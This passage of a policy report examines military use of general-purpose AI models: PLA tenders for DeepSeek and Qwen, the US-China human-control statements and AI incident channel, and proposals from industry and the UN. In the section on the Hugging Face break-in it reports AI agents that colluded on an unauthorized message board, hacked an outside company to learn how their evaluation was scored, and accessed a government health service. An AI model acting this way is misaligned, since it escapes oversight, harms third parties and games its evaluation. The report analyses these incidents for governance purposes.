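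In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report with newer examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a project that required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal military network without internet access. In another notice, the PLA asked for a DeepSeek or Qwen system to help write medical records. A third notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and included the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrases from a March 2025 notice. These two notices may concern one project at different stages, so counting notices could overstate the number of purchases.

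The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Yet John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter about chip exports that DeepSeek was "now integrated" into PLA systems. Some systems may well contain it, but a tender for integration does not show that a contractor completed the work or that soldiers rely on DeepSeek.

Chinese military researchers have used American models less directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about distillation. The fuller version on MyJoyOnline describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source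 code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

The total of 80 includes a few papers about shrinking image-recognition software to fit on a drone, which has little to do with general-purpose models. A distilled model also inherits only some of its teacher's abilities. But the review shows that a developer can keep its weights secret and still lose some control over what other models learn from its own.

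### From a notice to a server

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing encourages the PLA and state arms companies to work with civilian firms and universities. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it examined reported no state ownership, though it is unclear whether the policy is the reason. Cheung and Lau also found that private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts, and suggest that these firms may simply respond faster than state-owned ones.

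The Chinese military can buy a system built on an open model without involving the model's developer. A military unit publishes a request that names a model or describes a task, and contractors bid. The winner downloads the weights, installs them on the unit's servers, connects them to the unit's data, and may fine-tune the model. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi that is cleared for classified projects and mostly uses Huawei chips. Universities contribute research and patents, such as a Beihang University filing on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow aircraft.

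This works because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as Luong found in *Two Loops* (2026). It differs from the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic in several ways.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | A downloaded model in the PLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with the developer | The Pentagon or an integrator | Possibly nobody |
| Terms of use | Negotiated, then disputed | The licence published with the weights, if anyone enforces it |
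| New versions | The developer supplies them and the Pentagon tests them | The contractor fetches one when the unit wants it |
| Training records | Open to negotiation | Whatever the developer has published |
| What the developer can withhold | Its next model | Nothing already downloaded |

When the PLA has its own copy of an open model, no supplier can alter or withdraw it, but the PLA also goes without the help a supplier might provide, such as a warning when a civilian customer finds a fault. The PLA can require its contractors to test the model, and it can discipline them. According to the Asia Society (2025), it temporarily excluded universities from its procurement in November 2025. But contractors cannot hand over training records they never had, and the threat of exclusion has little effect on a developer that never bid for PLA contracts.

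The procurement clauses that might influence an American developer are therefore mostly useless here. Beijing could still regulate its developers or ask them directly for records. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If such a channel exists, the PLA could learn far more through it than through a tender.

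RSIS (2025) points out that the Pentagon has also explored similar uses of open models, and that modifying models after release is a problem for existing governance generally, not only in China's case.

### What the developers and Beijing have said

In 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders alone don't show that DeepSeek did so willingly, because anyone can download the weights it publishes. Showing this would require evidence of dealings between DeepSeek and the PLA.

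Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also warns that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the distillation papers.

China's defence ministry did not reply to questions about ChatBIT in 2024 or DeepSeek in 2025, but other ministries have spoken more openly about American policy. Beijing rejected the accusations about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do similar things. *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Washington barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek and outside products developed with it. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused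 the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and that the commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory. Both complaints have some merit as trade policy, but foreign governments cannot learn from them which models the PLA is running.

### China's position on military AI

China set out its position on military AI in a paper for the weapons convention's review conference in December 2021. The paper urged countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for human control over weapons, training for operators, and restraint in using immature technology that could do serious harm. Chinese defence leaders have since repeated the commitment to human control.

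The paper came out almost a year before ChatGPT and does not mention general-purpose models. It addresses governments, not the firms that train models. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks organisations that develop AI to make it more explainable and predictable, but the text is mainly civilian, and it directs its call for prudence in military AI to countries.

These statements are political commitments by the Chinese government and place no duty on DeepSeek or Alibaba. They cover military applications broadly enough to include a tool used in a headquarters, and the warning about immature technology seems to apply to a model that assigns targets too aggressively. But like the other military texts, they do not cover a model while a developer is training it for public use. In the 2021 paper, China does not promise to tell other states which systems the PLA uses or how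 it tests them.

### Disclosure by accident

No existing measure would have required China to disclose these uses or its DeepSeek tenders, even if China had supported them all. China never joined the Political Declaration, which lets endorsing states decide what to publish. It endorsed the first REAIM text, but that text has no reporting requirement. The General Assembly's resolutions only invite governments to submit their views.

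Yet outsiders can learn more from the tenders than from the diplomatic texts. A tender can give a purpose and a date in advance, as a Helsinki notification does, and it sometimes includes the model's name. The PLA publishes tenders to attract bids, especially from companies that have not worked with it before, so it has a reason to describe its needs accurately.

The PLA has no duty to keep publishing procurement notices. The documents that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and they never included classified requests, where the most sensitive uses presumably are. A foreign analyst who sees fewer notices cannot tell whether the PLA has lost interest or has become more careful about what it publishes. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States discuss decision-support systems with China, and they think minimum technical standards are more realistic than binding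 commitments.

In the meantime, the model's name is probably the most useful detail in a tender, because a foreign government can use it to identify which published weights to test in the simulated crises described earlier. That government still would not know which version the PLA had installed, or whether a commander would follow the model's advice. But the test results would be a better basis for questions to Beijing than a general promise of prudence.

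## US-China statements on human control and AI incidents

The United States and China can also question each other directly. Between November 2024 and November 2026, they announced a promise about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about military action. They do not seem to have published a joint text for any of these, so readers have to compare each government's account of what was agreed, and the two don't always match.

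### The nuclear promise of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. China's account of the meeting also included the point about nuclear weapons.

The wording covers the decision but not the work that informs it. The clause cut from the Political Declaration in 2023 would have covered that work. Neither government defined "control" or gave the other any evidence of it.

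The promise was easy to make, since no leader is likely to want a machine making that decision. But it was new for China, which had not joined the similar Western commitment of 2022.

### An agreement to talk, May 2026

The two governments had held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but neither those talks nor the nuclear promise led to much cooperation. AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, AFP reported.

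On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun formally announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS reviewed the visit the following week in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. AFP treated Guo's remarks as confirming Bessent's. They confirm that there would be talks, but Xinhua's report of them does not mention a protocol, non-state actors, a date or an agenda.

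Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Mythos, which the company had recently made available to a limited set of users, had helped bring the two sides together. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would build such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

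Bessent did not think the US and China would be holding discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China probably did not see the dialogue as a way to spread American rules.

### The incident channel, September 2026

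On 20 September, four days before Xi and Trump met at the White House, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

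The White House announced the result late on 25 September. Its fact sheet described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its preferred name for all AI, not only systems that far exceed human abilities, so an "SI incident" could presumably involve an ordinary commercial model.

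The US and China both announced the AI safety channel and said they would speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In China's account of the White House talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

China did not adopt the new name, however. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry later called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The name itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a small reason for caution about relying on one government's report of what both leaders agreed.

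The larger gap is the lack of a public definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out the next morning and added that it was unclear what notifications each side would give. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the earlier American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. The fact sheet does not include that threshold.

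In November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. EconoTimes reported a narrower version, in which each government would notify the other of incidents involving its own models. A week later there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

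Chinese commentary has been more specific about what is missing. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the November talks should settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also argued that the talks should decide which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. This is a good list, and the consequences for failing to report are probably the hardest item to agree on.

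### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), amount to at least three different rules:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
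- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The rule about "any" decision would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the rule about launching an operation might not, because a general could start the operation and leave every later choice to software. Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major" or what "involved" means. A person can be involved in a decision by approving it, watching it, or having the power to stop it. In a cyber operation, it is also unclear whether one approval covers everything an AI agent does over the following week.

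China has not publicly confirmed any of the three, as far as its readouts show. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men. In the longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" but says nothing about military decisions.

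Bessent's account may be accurate, because readouts leave things out and a promise of human involvement fits what Chinese officials have said since 2021. But it is hard to hold China to a promise it has not acknowledged. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where China could confirm Bessent's account.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month, and no report of it seems to have appeared since. The officials may have met quietly or treated the Shenzhen summit as the dialogue.

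### A rule about decisions and a channel for events

The rule on human involvement and the incident channel would reach general-purpose models in quite different ways.

A rule on human involvement in military decisions applies no matter which software contributed to them, whether Claude on a Pentagon network, a downloaded copy of DeepSeek on a Chinese military server, or a model that an army trained itself. Like other rules about use, it does not require the developer's consent and does not go out of date when a new version is released.

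The rule on human control is also easy to follow without making anything safer. An officer who orders a strike after reading an AI summary that presents a possibility as a fact has still followed the rule. A foreign government cannot see whether the rule was followed, because it sees at most the order.

Incidents reported through the channel need not be military. Either government could report a model's failure at a bank, in a developer's laboratory or at an army headquarters. The two governments could therefore share information about a model before any armed force had bought it, which the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts do not provide for. A warning would also be much more specific than a statement of principle, because it has to be about a particular failure.

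But the channel binds governments only loosely, and it does not bind developers or require them to tell their governments about failures. It is also unclear what Bessent meant by each side's own models. Alibaba trained Qwen, but anyone can run a copy. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, China might reasonably deny that the model counted as Chinese. The United States might say the same of Llama if the tool that PLA researchers built on it caused an incident.

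Taken literally, Xi's stated aim in Shenzhen of keeping all AI under human control would cover a developer's experiment in California, while Bessent's military version would not. Xi's aim is too general to enforce, but it applies to the kind of failure developers have had.

### Testing the channel on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two months before the two governments announced the channel, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation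 was scored.

No army took part, so a rule on human involvement in military action would not have applied. The incident channel might have.

OpenAI was best placed to know what had happened, because it had the agents' records. But its agents had been using an unsanctioned message board, so it was plainly not following everything they did. Hugging Face could have detected an intruder without knowing who or what it was. The American government would have depended on one of the two companies to tell it, unless an intelligence agency had noticed. This dependence is the weakest point in the arrangement, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received, and the public accounts of the channel don't mention any duty on firms to report.

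OpenAI could not have made the call because the channel connects governments. Bessent negotiated it, and China's commerce ministry has treated AI as part of the trade talks, so the most likely callers in September would have been officials who mostly deal with tariffs. The National Security Agency would understand the records better, but a call from an American spy agency about an American intrusion might not reassure Chinese officials.

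Those officials would then have had to decide whether the event was worth a call, and under a threshold of "national security threats", two sensible officials could have reached opposite answers. The attacker and the victim were both American companies, and the agents were after information about a test, so Washington could fairly have called it a domestic matter. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, and a Chinese official would immediately have wanted to know whether the agents had altered any files. Hundreds of agents had also attacked an outside target together without instructions, which a rival would want to know about wherever it happened.

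If they had decided to call, there were several things they could have said.

| Possible message | Use to Beijing | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The agents came from a company's test, and no official ordered the attack | Beijing need not treat it as a state operation | A government that had ordered an attack would send the same message |
| The company will shut the agents down by a stated hour | Any Chinese firm under attack could watch whether it stopped | The company may not have found every agent |
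| The agents used these network addresses | Chinese firms could search their own records | The list reveals something about the company's systems |
| The agents got in this way | Others could close the same gap | A reader could use the method before they did |

The promise to stop by a certain hour is the most useful of these, because a victim can check whether it was kept. It is the channel's closest equivalent to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The assurance that no official gave the order matters more but depends entirely on trust.

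A similar failure could easily cross a border. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and could simply ask what had happened. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers and would have had no quick way to tell it from espionage.

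American and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the warning, which came a few days before Bessent's proposal. But a developer might need days to work out what 1,200 agents had done, so the first call would have to contain very little information, perhaps only that the caller's side may be responsible and is investigating.

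For an open model, there might be nobody to make even that call. OpenAI had records because it was running the agents itself. If somebody had run the same experiment with a downloaded copy of Qwen on rented computers, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government would have known any more about it than anyone else.

Beijing probably learned more about the Hugging Face break-in from METR's public report than an official would have disclosed by telephone. A telephone channel would have been most useful in the weeks before that report. It would also help with incidents that a government or firm never makes public, though officials would be most reluctant to mention those.

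### Is it worth having without definitions?

Supporters of these steps mostly defend them as a beginning. Analysts told CBS News and the Associated Press that the September summit produced no breakthrough but set up working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should talk regularly before an emergency forces them to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

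Several people have proposed older institutions as models. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which still keep a line open day and night. Al-Sayed thinks the United States and China could follow this model if they avoid its limitations. The centres mostly pass on notices that arms control agreements require, such as notice of a missile launch, so their staff seldom have to decide whether an event counts. The staff of an AI channel would have to make that judgment themselves if there were no list of reportable events.

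According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepted that crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow were a useful example, but objected that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Even with the line open, one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning might make matters worse if the recipient took it as a cover story.

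A call made during a crisis might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call between the two defence ministers. Tying the AI dialogue to trade talks may keep it going while trade relations are good, but the next dispute over tariffs or chips could set it back.

Yuyuan Tantian has a good answer to the demand that definitions come first. Without notifications, there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. The two governments could therefore begin with a crude rule and refine it. For example, each could agree to report any intrusion into the other country's networks by an AI agent from one of its own firms, however harmless the motive. Officials could apply that rule without measuring how serious the intrusion was. The rule would have covered something like the Australian case, but not the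 Hugging Face break-in unless the agents had also reached a computer in China.

Definitions would help the rule on human involvement less, because neither government could check whether the other was following them. The best available evidence would be an order that each government gave its own forces and published in full. It would at least bind officers, who would have to answer to somebody for breaking it. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the American and Chinese experts proposed human control over consequential cyberattacks, which would be a natural addition. Bessent's account doesn't show whether such an attack counts as a "major military action".

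Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The penalty Yuyuan Tantian wants for failing to report an incident looks very unlikely under that policy. A list of reportable events might still be possible, since it would leave each government in charge of its own firms.

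Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the channel a good first step but notes that a notification works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has also put pre-release checks on the American side's expected agenda, although China's public summary did not list them. Discussing these checks would extend the dialogue to models that developers can still change, beyond what armies and governments do afterwards.

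## Measures addressed to models and their developers

The US-China incident channel could carry reports of a failure in any model, but it connects two governments. Two other efforts involve the firms that make the models. In 2023 a workshop co-hosted by OpenAI proposed confidence-building measures for general-purpose models. In early 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies involved in military AI, although its drafters were still writing the guidelines that autumn.

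### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the workshop for guests from AI firms, government, universities and civil society. Ten of the proceedings' 23 named authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Hugging Face, although Shoker and colleagues note that the claims do not represent the views of any author's employer.

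The argument for cooperation is that rivals could work together on safety and still compete on performance, because making a model safer is different from making it more capable. A developer can improve a model's knowledge of nuclear physics without changing how it responds to a request for a bomb design, and can publish its tests of those responses without revealing how it trained the model. The argument seems right for a list of questions that a model should refuse. It is less convincing for tests of what a model can do, because a foreign army could learn from a thorough result how capable the model is.

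### From hotlines to shared tests

The workshop proposed seven measures, and the proceedings add an eighth, on publishing procedures. The first measure is hotlines, which would let one government tell another who or what was responsible for an alarming act. Shoker and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system first identified the plane as military and later corrected this, but the crew kept to the first identification. With more AI involved, outsiders would find it even harder to separate the machine's mistake from the crew's. The participants noted that a hotline is useless if the other government doesn't answer, as when Beijing declined an American call about a Chinese balloon in 2023. They also noted that, with three major military powers, one might exploit a crisis call between the other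 two.

Incident sharing would work like near-miss reporting in aviation. Workshop participants wanted a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. A third party might have to run it, much as computer emergency response teams coordinate reports of cyberattacks. They did not settle what counts as an incident, why a firm would report one, or how to get accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Three years later, the US-China channel also ran into the problem of defining an incident.

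In a system card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave. The participants wanted cards for defence to cover the risk that people rely on the system too much. A good card might also help foreign observers interpret an accident. One would have been useful in 2021, when a UN report described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon and started an argument about what the drone had done.

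But outsiders have trouble verifying a card because it often describes the base model, while the public can use only a version that the developer has trained further. Shoker and colleagues add that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their base models can do.

A government that won't describe its military AI systems could still publish how it tests and approves them, or the minimum performance it accepts. If it wanted to reveal less, it could name the officials who approve worrying capabilities, or list only the capabilities that need their approval. Disclosing such procedures is the most modest idea in the proceedings and possibly the easiest to adopt, since governments already publish some of this information.

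Provenance records and watermarks address forged content, such as the fake video of March 2022 in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A provenance record attached to a file can state which model and version produced the file and who edited it later. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output itself. Both have weaknesses. Someone can remove a text watermark by paraphrasing, and some image watermarks do not survive ordinary compression. States may also prefer content that nobody can trace to them. Still, a state could unilaterally promise to mark what it produces for diplomacy and security.

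The remaining measures involve joint work. In collaborative red teaming, several parties test a model together. This takes little technical background because the aim is often to discover what the model can do. The participants pointed to Locked Shields, a NATO cyber exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imagined accident and learn how the other side would respond. Developers could also share datasets of dangerous questions, so a small firm without its own chemists could check whether its model refuses to answer. These datasets would cover only dangers that somebody has already found, and arms export rules restrict some of the most relevant information.

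Shoker and colleagues suggested that governments fold these measures into existing commitments such as the Political Declaration, then a draft. The proceedings appeared in August 2023, three months before the final Declaration, but none of the Declaration's ten measures calls for a system card, an incident database or joint testing. These would have fit fairly well, since a system card would give auditors a document to review under measure F, and shared incident reports would help an army detect failures under measure J. Endorsing states could still add such measures, even without the United States.

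Participants also pointed out that diplomats cannot give assurances about capabilities they do not know their own country has. The main reward participants considered for cooperating, access to shared data and testing facilities, might not tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

### What governments and firms have adopted

System cards are the measure developers have adopted most widely. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 before the workshop's report appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic still publish them with major new models. Both companies write them mainly for customers, researchers and regulators. No government seems to have used one to reassure a rival about its armed forces.

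Joint testing has also happened, mostly among firms and allies. Several developers opened their models to public red teaming at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. The American and British AI safety institutes have also run joint tests, though the two countries had little need for reassurance about each other. Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and others belong to a coalition that writes technical standards for recording the origin of media, and in 2023 AI companies made commitments to the White House on marking images and audio. Both efforts were aimed mostly at misleading content online.

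Incident reporting has developed piecemeal. Public databases of AI incidents existed before the workshop and relied largely on news reports. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to the authorities, which are not required to tell other governments.

The US-China incident channel, which combines a hotline with incident sharing, is the clearest case of rival states taking up a measure from the list. There is no public sign that the workshop inspired the channel. Table-top exercises and other joint work may be easier to arrange outside official talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security, and UNIDIR (2026) reports that people from the Tsinghua centre discussed confidence-building measures with it at the A Coruña summit.

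Governments accept in principle that transparency builds confidence. Japan, for example, called it an important confidence-building measure in its views on the General Assembly's resolution. But a government that wants to be open about a model it bought needs cooperation from the developer as well as from its own army.

### UNIDIR's framework for companies

The workshop offered options for firms and governments. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to become a common standard for companies. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, calls such a standard vital for states and, like UNIDIR's director, points to the design choices companies make.

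UNIDIR published the web page *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) on 29 January and launched the framework with the UN human rights office at the A Coruña summit a few days later. The launch began a drafting process. The two organisations had already held a closed meeting with industry representatives, who discussed how models might be misused, where testing falls short and whether a framework would be valuable at this point. UNIDIR promised to involve governments, regional organisations, academics and campaign groups too. When the page was updated in August, it still presented the framework as a proposal, and in October UNIDIR was still planning to consult software developers and others.

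It is therefore too early to say what the framework will require of firms at each stage. UNIDIR considers design, data practices, testing, and maintenance and support after deployment important, but it has not published specific requirements for any of them. It also does not mention retirement. Leaving that stage out would be a serious omission for commercial models, because when a developer withdraws an old version, an army that rents access loses the version it has tested and has to move to one it may not have tested.

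For now, companies that want a finished text can use the Global Commission's 2025 report, which includes guidance for industry across a system's life. According to a GC REAIM event summary, commissioner Michael Horowitz said the report connects civilian discussions of AI safety with military discussions of how to use AI. UNIDIR's guidelines could go further by specifying what a firm should document and whom it should inform.

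It is unclear whether the guidelines will cover a firm that trained its model for the public. UNIDIR addresses "industry actors in the field of artificial intelligence in the military domain", which plainly includes an integrator but perhaps not the developer of the underlying model. The framework will also build on work in the General Assembly's First Committee. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* leaves out civilian AI. If UNIDIR's drafters copied that scope, the main training run of a general-purpose model would probably fall outside it.

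However, the framework is also founded on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which all companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through business relationships, even if they did not contribute to it. A developer that sells to an integrator has such a relationship, but the principles would be harder to apply to a developer that published its weights and never learned who downloaded them. Many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that the researchers are often unaware of this.

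SIPRI and the UN's disarmament office have tried to reach civilian developers more directly. According to SIPRI, their joint initiative on responsible innovation ran from 2022 to 2025 and addressed the dangers civilian AI can pose to international peace, including its misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development. The initiative applied earlier in a model's life cycle than any military text does, but it promoted good practice among developers without giving an army or a rival anything to check.

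No firm has publicly adopted the UNIDIR framework, and there is little to adopt until its guidelines are finished. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others chose not to be listed. UNIDIR states that contributing does not imply endorsement or a binding commitment.

### An update that drops a word

Suppose the developer of the army's summarising tool releases a new version, trained to write more directly because office workers complained that the old one hedged too much. About one patrol report in ten contains the word "may", and the new version drops the word from one in ten of those.

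The army's testers would easily find these omissions if they knew where to look. Testing 30 reports that contain a "may" would give them about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one omission. Testing 30 reports chosen at random would give them only about a 26 per cent chance, because most of those reports contain no "may" to drop. A single sentence from the developer about the change in style would therefore help more than several hundred extra tests. It would be even more helpful to an army in a hurry, such as one following the Pentagon's goal of fielding new models within 30 days. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) describes this policy of "AI model parity".

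Under the workshop's proposals, the developer would publish a system card, which should describe the new version's more direct writing and list any weaknesses that testers found. The card might not mention the dropped "may", since the developer tested the model on emails and news articles rather than patrol reports. If the developer also shared its tests, the army could adapt them and run them on the finished tool, including the integrator's instructions. If a bank had already noticed that the new version reported possible fraud as definite, the army could learn of the problem through incident sharing.

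The UNIDIR framework has no rule for model updates yet. An update is a form of maintenance, so the guidelines could reasonably call for advance notice, a description of the change and help with retesting. They would also have to specify who notifies whom, because a developer may deal only with the integrator, and an integrator that has promised smooth service might install the update without telling the army.

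| Source of information | What the army would learn | What another state would learn |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The change in style, and whatever faults the developer's tests found | The same, if the developer publishes the card |
| Shared tests | How to check its own tool for the fault | How to check the public model |
| Incident sharing | That another customer has found a similar fault | Nothing, unless it has access to the reports |
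| The army's published procedures | Nothing new | That the army retests after updates, if it says so |
| Hotline | Nothing | A warning, but only once something has gone wrong |
| UNIDIR framework | Nothing certain until the guidelines exist | Probably only what good practice looks like |

Provenance records could help inside the headquarters. If every summary recorded the model version that produced it, an officer who discovered the fault in March could find all the summaries affected since January. Neither scheme includes this use, but the technique already allows it.

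Another state could learn quite a lot about the public model by reading the card on the day of release and running the same tests. But it would not know that the army used this model, whether the army had installed the update or kept the old version, or whether the government version had the same fault. Those are the important facts for a rival worried that an officer might bomb a bridge because of a bad summary, and only the army could supply them. Even without naming the model, the army could announce that it retests every tool after an update.

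### Promises that firms can withdraw

Firms have abandoned several voluntary promises about military AI. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that Meta and Google quietly removed long-standing commitments not to use AI in weapons or surveillance. *When algorithms go to war*, by Privacy International and the peace organisation PAX, concludes more generally that companies have given up their own ethical and legal red lines.

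Sarah Shoker, lead author of the workshop's proceedings, led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and has since become one of the sharper critics of such promises. When Shoker joined in 2021, OpenAI banned all military use, but in 2024 it replaced the ban with wording that was "light on specifics". In February 2026 OpenAI told Bloomberg that the use of its open models in a Pentagon trial of drone swarms would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker points out in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the policy's meaning depends on whether turning a commander's voice into digital instructions counts as helping to build a weapon. Shoker thinks firms keep their policies vague to preserve their options.

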